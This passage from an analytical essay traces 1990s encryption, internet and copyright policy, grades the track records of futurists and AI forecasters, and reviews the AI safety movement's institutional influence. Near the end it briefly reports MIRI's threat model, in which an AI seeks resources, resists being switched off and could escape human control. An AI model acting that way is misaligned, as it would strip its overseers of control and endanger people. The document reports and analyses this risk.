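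A federal judge in California ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and 1997, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two to one in May 1999. Its ruling, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, RSA Data Security and the National Association of Manufacturers. But the ruling never became a binding precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew it that autumn so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before they could, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

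### Cypherpunks and exporters

The best evidence on who defeated key escrow comes from the eleven participants, including officials, executives and campaigners, whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed in 2021. Most of them gave industry the main credit. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called it "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He remembered PGP as "background noise" because few people could work out how to use it, and said briefings for senior officials never treated the lawsuits as important. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, instead thought the court rulings were the main cause. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer until 1994, doubted that privacy groups could have won alone but considered them formidable in alliance with Silicon Valley.

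These memories date from more than twenty years later and concern the end of key escrow in about 1997, so they are weaker evidence about the export rules of 1999 and 2000. By then the government had lost in an appeals court, and 258 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to lift most of the limits. Lobbying by exporters is enough to explain why companies like Microsoft got permission to sell strong encryption abroad. The movement is more likely to have brought about the exemption for open-source code, which helped people who gave their software away, as Zimmermann had, and covered the kind of publication over which Bernstein had sued.

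The movement also influenced a 1994 law that required telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps. Under pressure from privacy groups, Congress added a clause exempting companies from decoding calls that customers had encrypted themselves. Without the civil-liberties groups and cypherpunks, exporters would probably still have won their case, but perhaps later, and they might have settled for strong encryption with a spare key.

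### Magaziner's framework

President Clinton had put Ira Magaziner, an adviser who had led his failed plan for national health insurance, in charge of policy on internet commerce. In July 1997 the White House (1997) published the result, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It had five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
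3. Where government has to act, it should aim for a simple, predictable and minimal legal environment.
4. Governments should recognise that the internet is unlike earlier media, so rules for telephones or television may not suit it.
5. The rules should be consistent across borders.

Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). This was a large change for an administration that had begun with plans for public investment. Simon, in the *Wilson Quarterly*, contrasts the Framework with a December 1992 speech in which Gore said new high-capacity networks "ought to be built by the federal government".

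The Framework reads much like cyberlibertarian writing, but it came from eighteen federal agencies with help from companies and trade associations. *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, reports that Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act. Barlow would still have found it far too active, because it called for governments to enforce contracts, prevent fraud and negotiate trade agreements. It also supported key recovery and stronger copyright, the two policies his allies were fighting hardest. The administration had business reasons for nearly everything in it, and there is no clear sign that the movement changed the text.

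The Framework was a statement of policy, and Congress did not always follow it. Magaziner wanted companies to write their own privacy rules, but in October 1998 Congress required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Framework had more success with trade. Members of the World Trade Organization temporarily agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they were still renewing that agreement in 2024. Opponents of strict rules for AI now cite the Framework as a model.

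### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The Framework opposed new taxes on the internet, and so did Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, the sponsors of Section 230. They introduced the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1997, and Congress passed it the next year as part of a spending bill. For three years, it stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access, though states that already had such taxes could keep them. The Act also banned taxes that singled out online business, so a state could not tax a newspaper's online edition while leaving the printed one untaxed.

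Governors and mayors disliked losing a source of revenue. Online services and telephone companies liked the Act because it kept their customers' bills down, and few members of Congress wanted to defend a new tax. Cyberlibertarians agreed with the aim, but the Act would probably have passed without them. It also fit awkwardly with their own theory because it worked through preemption, in which the federal government limits what states can do.

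Congress kept extending the ban on internet access taxes and made it permanent in 2016. The states that had kept their old taxes had to end them by mid-2020.

Online shoppers often paid no sales tax because of a 1992 Supreme Court ruling about mail-order companies, though many thought the Act had made their purchases tax-free. Under the ruling, a state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. Customers were supposed to pay the state directly, but hardly any did. The Court overturned that rule in 2018 in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, and states soon began requiring large online sellers to collect the tax. That ended a tax advantage more valuable than the part of the hands-off policy that Congress had written into law, which survived.

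### Who controls the root file?

When someone types a web address, their computer must find the number of the machine that holds the site. The search starts from the root file, a short list of endings such as .com and .fr, with the machines that keep the records for each. Whoever edits this file can add or remove endings, so the internet has a central point of control despite its reputation for having none.

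In the mid-1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, decided what went into the root file, the internet's master list of domain endings such as .com, under a contract with the Defense Department. The company Network Solutions maintained the file and had a monopoly on selling .com names. Many engineers thought people like Postel should run the system by "rough consensus", without government involvement. Postel and several international bodies planned to add new endings and move control to an organisation based in Geneva, but the American government objected.

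In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the machines that distributed the root file to take it from his computer instead of from Network Solutions, and they did. Magaziner complained, and within about a week Postel had reversed the change and called it a test. Barlow had written two years earlier that governments had no means of enforcement that internet users needed to fear, but Postel depended on a federal contract and a university job.

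The Commerce Department then invited the private sector to set up a non-profit body to run the system. Postel and his lawyer drafted its rules, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California on 30 September 1998. Its first chair was Esther Dyson, a co-author of the "Magna Carta" and a former chair of EFF. No other cyberlibertarian of the period held as important a post in running the internet.

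The movement got a private body, ICANN, where it might have got a United Nations agency, but ICANN fell short of self-government in three ways. The American government kept the right to approve changes to the root file. In 2005, after complaints from religious conservatives, it asked ICANN to delay a new .xxx ending for pornography, which ICANN did not approve until 2011. Trademark owners won a procedure that let them take, without going to court, domain names that others had registered in bad faith. Ordinary users elected five of ICANN's directors in 2000, including a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, but ICANN abolished these elections two years later.

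In *Ruling the Root* (2002), Milton Mueller argues that ICANN was a new kind of global regulator despite the talk of self-regulation. The US government had planned to give up its role by the autumn of 2000 but kept it until October 2016. Cyberlibertarians probably helped make a private body look legitimate. But the administration already preferred private leadership and did not want to hand control to other governments, so it would very likely have chosen something similar without the cyberlibertarians.

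### Defeat on copyright

Barlow thought copyright was finished, because it had always depended on controlling physical objects like books and records. Film studios and record companies concluded instead that they needed stronger laws, because copying had become almost free. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Clinton signed in October 1998, gave them two such laws.

One provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act made it illegal to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so. For example, copyright law might well allow a teacher to show a class a thirty-second clip from a film they own on DVD, but copying the clip means breaking the disc's encryption, which the Act forbids unless an exemption applies. Librarians and computer scientists protested and got some narrow exceptions, plus a review every three years at which the Library of Congress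 can grant others.

Under the other law, if a user uploads a song without permission, the copyright owner can send the website a notice, and the site avoids liability by taking the song down promptly. If the user objects, the site puts the song back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Websites needed this protection because Section 230 had left copyright out, but it was much weaker than their protection against libel claims.

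The movement lost for several reasons. In 1997 the United States had signed two treaties requiring legal protection for digital locks. Copyright companies were also large exporters, so the economic argument that had helped the cypherpunks now counted against the movement. The movement was also divided, since the "Magna Carta" called for clear property rights online. Most important, the telephone companies and online services made a separate bargain. They had opposed early versions of the bill because they might be liable for their customers' copying, and once they had the notice system they had little reason to fight over digital locks. Jessica Litman, in *Digital Copyright* (2001), describes how Congress had long left copyright law to negotiations among the affected industries, in which the public was not represented. The Senate passed the bill by 99 votes to none.

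The movement also lost in court. When the hacker magazine *2600* published a program that unlocked DVDs, the studios sued, and EFF helped defend the magazine. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code was speech, as Bernstein had argued, but upheld the ban on such programs because Congress could regulate the code's function.

The movement did better when it had corporate allies. In 2011 Congress considered two bills, SOPA and PIPA, that would have made websites legally responsible for far more of their users' copying. Dolber (2021), in *Communications Policy and Cultural Political Economy*, points out that the bills threatened the business of YouTube and social networks, which set Silicon Valley against Hollywood. In January 2012 Wikipedia and thousands of other sites shut down for a day in protest, and Congress shelved both bills, leaving the 1998 Act in force.

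### Governments use local companies

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) how governments could regulate a network that crossed their borders. Governments could act against the internet providers, search engines, banks and other companies on their own territory that their citizens depended on to use a foreign website, so they did not need to reach the website directly.

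Their main example was Yahoo, which a French judge ordered in 2000 to stop people in France from seeing Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and it was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. It also had a French subsidiary whose assets the court could seize. In January 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, though it said it was acting for its own reasons.

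This method works less well on websites with nothing to lose in the country. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect children from harmful material, and since July 2025 pornography sites have had to check users' ages. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan, which has no British office and had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. As Goldsmith and Wu would predict, Ofcom's strongest remaining power is to ask British judges to order payment companies to stop serving a site or internet providers to block it.

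The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It keeps the older rule that a website is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about, and adds duties about how the site operates. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for an independent audit each year. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because its blue ticks misled users about which accounts it had verified. Later that month the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. By then governments were arguing over whose rules American platforms should follow, rather than leaving the internet alone as Barlow had told them to.

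The United States has kept more of the hands-off approach, though less than before. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The Court struck down the indecency ban in 1997 partly because websites had no practical way to do this.

### Encryption since Snowden

Cyberlibertarians have had more lasting success on encryption than on the rest of their programme. However, documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the agency had found other ways to get the access that key escrow would have given it. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had planted a weakness in an international encryption standard, and RSA's software had used the flawed method by default. Apple and Google responded to the leaks by strengthening encryption on their phones. The FBI's director then asked for access to encrypted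 messages, much as his predecessors had in 1993, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*. Congress did not require companies to provide it.

American officials have since become less hostile to encryption. In late 2024 the public learned that Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials from the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency advised people to use encrypted messages, which hackers could not read even if they controlled the network. Critics of Clipper had warned for thirty years that criminals and spies could exploit any access built for the police.

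Britain is now the most determined opponent of strong encryption among Western governments. In January 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups that even Apple could not decode. Apple withdrew the feature from British users the next month instead of building a way in. American officials objected because the order could have exposed Americans' data, and in August they announced that Britain had dropped it. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users. EU governments spent three years debating a plan to make messaging services scan for images of child abuse, including in encrypted chats. In November 2025 they agreed on a version without compulsory scanning.

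Jim Dempsey, who campaigned against key escrow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jarvis and Martin that encryption is now hard to restrict because deadlock no longer favours the government. In the 1990s, the export limits stayed in place until somebody changed them. Now billions of people already have strong encryption on their phones, and they will keep it if the two sides remain deadlocked.

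## How accurate were the movements' predictions?

Most of the movements' best-known predictions were wrong. Their members were better at predicting machines than what people and governments would do with them, and forecasts about AI have so far followed the same pattern. Movements sometimes kept their influence after a wrong forecast, and they seldom gained any from an accurate one.

### How to score an old forecast

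Scoring a prediction requires knowing what the forecaster claimed and by when, and many claims are too vague to score. For example, Graphic Arts Corporation's *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933) said that North America stood on "the threshold of a new era of well-being". It gave no date and no measure of well-being, so nothing could prove the claim wrong.

Howard Scott's radio address of January 1933 is harder to score. He warned of 20 million unemployed within eighteen months. American Heritage quotes him denying that he was forecasting chaos or doom, but notes that he then did so. If he meant only that such unemployment was possible, no outcome could refute him. For this reason, Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022, does not score statements that something "may" happen. But Scott's listeners would have heard a forecast, and it was a bad one, since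 about 11 million Americans were unemployed in 1934.

Other forecasts can't be judged right or wrong because they depended on conditions that weren't met. Viktor Glushkov expected his Soviet computer network to earn at least five times its cost, but the government never built it. Song Jian's projection of a Chinese population of 4.3 billion in 2080 assumed three children per woman, but the birth rate had already fallen below that.

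Someone then has to judge the outcome and allow for how easy the forecast was. Suppose two futurists each made ten predictions in 1970 about the year 2000. One wrote things like "most Americans will still travel by car" and got nine right. The other wrote things like "people will send each other letters by computer" and got four right. The second futurist scored lower but would have been far more useful to a reader in 1970.

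When forecasters change the date of a prediction, the original still counts in judging their accuracy. The Technocrats expected the price system to collapse by 1937, and later said it would happen before 1940. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Luu notes that Ehrlich also revised his date, changing the text to "1970s and 1980s".

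### The movements' record

The table scores the main predictions clear enough to judge. Luu found most of Alvin Toffler's claims in *Future Shock* too vague to grade, but two had dates.

| Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technocrats: the price system will collapse | 1937, then before 1940 | Americans went on using money | Wrong twice |
| Technocrats: machines will cause permanent mass unemployment | None | American unemployment fell to about 1 per cent in 1944, and its yearly average has stayed below 10 per cent since | Wrong |
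| M. King Hubbert (1956): American oil production will peak | About 1965 to 1970 | It peaked in 1970, but new drilling methods took it past that level in 2018 | Right on the date, wrong about a lasting decline |
| Toffler (1970): flexible "adhocracies" will replace bureaucracies | 1995 to 2020 | Companies and governments kept their hierarchies | Wrong |
| Toffler (1970): people will colonise the ocean | Before 2000 | A few divers stayed in underwater research stations | Wrong |
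| China's open letter (1980): ageing will not be a problem | 2020 | The party cited ageing in 2015 when it decided to end the one-child limit | Wrong |
| Cypherpunks (1993): encryption will spread whatever the law says | None | Billions of people have it on their phones | Right |
| "Magna Carta" (1994): government will shrink, perhaps by half | None | American federal spending rose from about 20 to 23 per cent of the economy by 2024 | Wrong |
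| "Magna Carta" (1994): networks will take power from large organisations | None | Anyone can publish, but a few companies run the main services | Mostly wrong |
| John Perry Barlow (1996): states cannot enforce their laws online | None | States enforce many laws through local companies and banks | Mostly wrong |

If Barlow meant that governments could not enforce their laws online at all, the French ruling against Yahoo disproved him within five years. He may have meant only that no government can control everything online, which is true. The message board 4chan, for example, has refused to pay its British fine. But no government can enforce every law offline either, so this weaker prediction was too easy to get right.

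The "Magna Carta" was right that people would be able to copy knowledge at almost no cost, but wrong to conclude that large organisations would lose power as a result. Cheap copying also meant that a large website could serve another million users for very little, and users preferred the sites with the most people or material. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google, which handled about nine in ten American web searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly. The internet did take power from some large organisations, such as newspapers and record companies, but much of that power went to other large organisations.

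### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Critics could have chosen these predictions because they failed, but studies that score a whole set of forecasts are less open to that objection. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with general technical expertise did at most slightly better than others, and experts in the particular subject did no better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

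Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. One reason is that the invention must arrive and the effect must then follow. If an invention has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and a predicted effect has a 50 per cent chance of following when it does, the whole prediction has only a 25 per cent chance of being right. Another reason is that the effect depends on how people respond. The Technocrats correctly predicted that machines would let fewer workers make more goods, but were wrong about what employers, customers and governments would do next.

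The most famous set of professional forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with backgrounds in science and industry to grade each one separately:

1. Bingo: a remarkable prediction that came true.
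2. Okay: a good prediction that came true.
3. Not yet: it might still happen.
4. Oops: wrong.
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. For example, grades of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 average exactly 2, so the forecast passes. If one judge changed a 2 to a 3, the average would rise to 2.125 and the forecast would fail.

The judges counted about 45 of the 100 forecasts as correct. Those they rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Those they rated lowest included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosions for mining. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50 per cent. He thinks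 this is because computing power was already growing steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the claims that these 100 innovations were very likely. They also said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that they did not mean anything weaker by "very likely". He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on those at odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first 100 were more than 83 per cent likely.

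The Brier score gives an idea of how much this confidence hurt their accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 90 per cent chance, each of their 45 successes adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of their 55 failures adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.45. Someone with no knowledge of the subject who gave every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25.

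That comparison is slightly unfair because it ignores that choosing 100 possible inventions, of which 45 will exist in 33 years, takes some knowledge. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't tell how much knowledge it took.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* takes a more generous view of such results. Karnofsky was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics had replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather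 than for accurate predictions.

Arb's researchers spent about eight weeks searching roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | Share right, counting them as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
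| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a claim not based on any trend. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on telephone screens. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, written for Arb, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

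Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found their predictions much less accurate. The most accurate of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, was right 10 per cent of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 per cent of the time in the part of his book that Luu read. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects computers to transform human life within decades, was right on 4 of 59 predictions, or 7 per cent. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited the same list of predictions to claim that he was 86 per cent accurate.

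Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages instead of counting them as wrong. But counting them all as wrong lowers the three scores by only four to nine points, as the last column of the table shows. Vague claims probably matter more. For example, Arb marked as right a statement that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well" find its fullest use, which Luu would not have graded at all. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Luu and Karnofsky were also mostly assessing different people. Luu accepts that even on a stricter count the science fiction writers would score higher than the futurists he assessed.

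Karnofsky and Luu both assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 using volunteers' grades, which ran from 1 for true to 5 for false. Karnofsky added up the votes and found that false outnumbered true by almost three to one, but still put Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged the votes on each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to 1, or "true". Karnofsky's assessment is too generous given these results, but Luu's method is harsh. If seven of nine volunteers graded a prediction 1 and two graded it 5, the average would be 1.9, which Luu would not count as true but Albright would, since his cut-off is 2.

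Graders can also disagree when they use the same scale. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had an AI model use Arb's scale to grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Its grades matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and were usually stricter where they differed.

Karnofsky asks whether long-range forecasts contain any information, whereas Luu asks whether anyone should rely on them. A forecaster who is right 40 per cent of the time about things that seemed unlikely is worth listening to, but a government that built a programme on one of those forecasts would probably still lose its money.

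Luu thinks deep knowledge of a subject makes predictions more accurate. His examples of better forecasters include Steve Yegge, a software engineer who got about half of his nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw how important the web browser would become. This seems to contradict Wise, who found that expertise helped little. But Luu chose these people because he remembered them doing well, and Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead in his own industry. Expertise may well help over a few years, but Luu's examples are weak evidence that it helps over fifty.

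### Forecasts about AI

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress, the opposite of Kurzweil's error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

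| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
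| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd attributes his own underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall halfway back to its old speed. He also misread the test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent may later double from 10 to 20, but a forecaster who expects another two-point gain will predict 12.

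These errors are not independent. The same few models raised the scores in mathematics and programming and brought in the revenue, so a forecaster who misjudged the speed of progress would get several questions wrong. Eighteen months is also a short test. But the errors were large, and they are evidence against the common belief that people who forecast rapid progress in AI always exaggerate.

Some predictions were exaggerated. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would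 earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The choice of forecasts affects the result here too. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, had settled five of them by September 2026 and found only one correct, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The incorrect predictions included Elon Musk's that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's list comes largely from surveys and panels, whose members have less reason to seek attention. He also judges late predictions less harshly. He found company leaders only slightly too optimistic because what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen, whereas the Ledger would count a prediction that came true a year late as a miss.

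Outspoken sceptics have also predicted badly. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta, Facebook's owner, "kind of a dying company". Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* found from Meta's accounts that its revenue rose by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Recent AI forecasts show the same gap Wise found between predictions of inventions and predictions of their effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical forecasts held up. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then AI agents working in groups. His political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate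 ideological zones. *AI 2027* similarly had China bringing its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

The AI safety movement's main prediction is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while accelerationists expect it to bring great abundance. Both predictions are about the technology's effects, and they usually have no date. Correctly forecasting how AI will score on a test is some evidence of understanding the technology, but it does not show which movement is right.

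### Accuracy and influence

In the earlier cases, more accurate predictions did not have more effect on policy. William Ogburn's 1937 report listed 13 inventions, eight of which became common, but it had no clear effect on policy. Song Jian's estimate of China's ideal population was little better than a guess, yet his work probably made the one-child rule harsher. The Technocrats' predictions were wrong, but that does not explain why they changed very little. They had lost their chance with Congress by early 1933, years before the first date they had predicted for the collapse. The failed predictions did more damage inside the movement, causing growing dissent after the war.

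Governments usually have to act before anyone can check a forecast. In 1974, the House told its committees to study the future, 26 years before the end of the period covered by Kahn and Wiener's list. Leaders also choose among forecasts for their own reasons, as China's did when Song's projections supported a limit on births that some of them already wanted. Even an accurate forecast may not lead to action, as happened with Ogburn's warning about the mechanical cotton picker.

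The cypherpunks, who campaigned for encryption, are the best example of a movement that was both right and successful, though exporters' lobbying did more to change the rules than the cypherpunks' foresight did. The 2024 breach of American wiretap systems bore out the warnings of the Clipper chip's opponents. Those warnings may have influenced officials once they came true, since FBI officials advised the public to use encrypted messages only after the breach.

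## What has the AI safety movement put into law and institutions?

The AI safety movement has supplied governments with staff, tests and legal wording, but by December 2026 it had not won a binding federal law in the United States. Its clearest successes are Britain's AI Security Institute and laws in California and New York that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. It also influenced an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked. In September 2026 Trump's administration attacked effective altruism by name. Two weeks later the administration signed an agreement with AI companies that included outside audits, which the movement had long wanted.

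### How AI safety and effective altruism overlap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group founded in 2000, takes the movement's starkest view. AI companies train their systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system will end up with. Whatever its goals, the system would usually achieve them better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch it off. If it were also much cleverer than its supervisors, it could secure all three, and people might die as a side effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that MIRI wants governments to act together to halt AI development or control it strictly.

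Sceptics often dispute the step about aims, because a system can answer questions well without having a goal it would defend against its users. Many people in the movement are also less certain than MIRI. They think a catastrophe is possible and ask for tests, incident reports and a legal power to stop a dangerous model.

This worry is older than effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began asking people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Their followers worked on causes like malaria and farm animals, and many came to AI through the same kind of calculation. Suppose $1 million of mosquito nets would save 200 lives. Spending the same money on a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an AI disaster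 that would kill 8 billion people would save 8,000 lives on average. But nobody can measure a chance that small. If it were one in a hundred million, the average would fall to 80 lives and the nets would be the better choice.

Effective altruism and the AI safety movement overlap, but many people belong to only one of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he has never belonged to the effective altruism movement, though journalists have found close ties to it among his early staff and funders. In both movements, some members join AI companies to make them safer, while others think those companies should stop.

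### Grants, fellows and tests

Most of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). By late 2023 it was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The movement also built organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and governments that wanted such tests had few alternatives. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded one of the first, the Alignment Research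 Center, which examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

Grants and fellowships are evidence of access to government, which is weaker than evidence of a changed decision. A fellow writes memos that a senator may ignore, whereas Charles Hitch could install his own system at the Pentagon after he took charge of its budget in 1961.

### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. At first it was meant to build up Britain's own AI abilities as well as make AI safe. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to run it, an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Inforrm, a British law blog, published a legal scholar's view that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action.

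The taskforce then recruited from the movement. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that Christiano had joined the taskforce and that his research centre was a partner for Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak pressed other governments before the summit to say that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". At the summit, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

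Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the summit. Britain would probably have spent money on AI without the movement, because ChatGPT had alarmed governments and the taskforce came first. But it was unusual to spend that money on a state laboratory for testing whether models might escape human control, and the appointments, the summit partners and the wording all suggest the movement's influence. Sunak gave the institute no power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it has depended on the companies' cooperation.

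The institute outlasted Sunak's government. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work towards crime and national security. It is still a research body inside the science ministry, and one of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's adviser on AI. In October 2026 the institute and the Cabinet Office announced measures against AI risks. That month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grew.

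### Biden's order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, much of it about privacy, discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI. The movement had most to do with the requirement that any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations tell the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. A computer doing a billion billion calculations a second would take about three years to reach that number.

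The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* says the RAND Corporation "heavily shaped" the order and had received $25 million from Open Philanthropy. The article is hostile to the movement, and RAND has advised governments on new weapons and technologies since the 1940s, so the grant does not prove that the funder chose the rule. Still, the movement specialised in the risks of models more powerful than any yet built. Officials who cared mainly about biased hiring software would have had little use for a threshold based on computing power.

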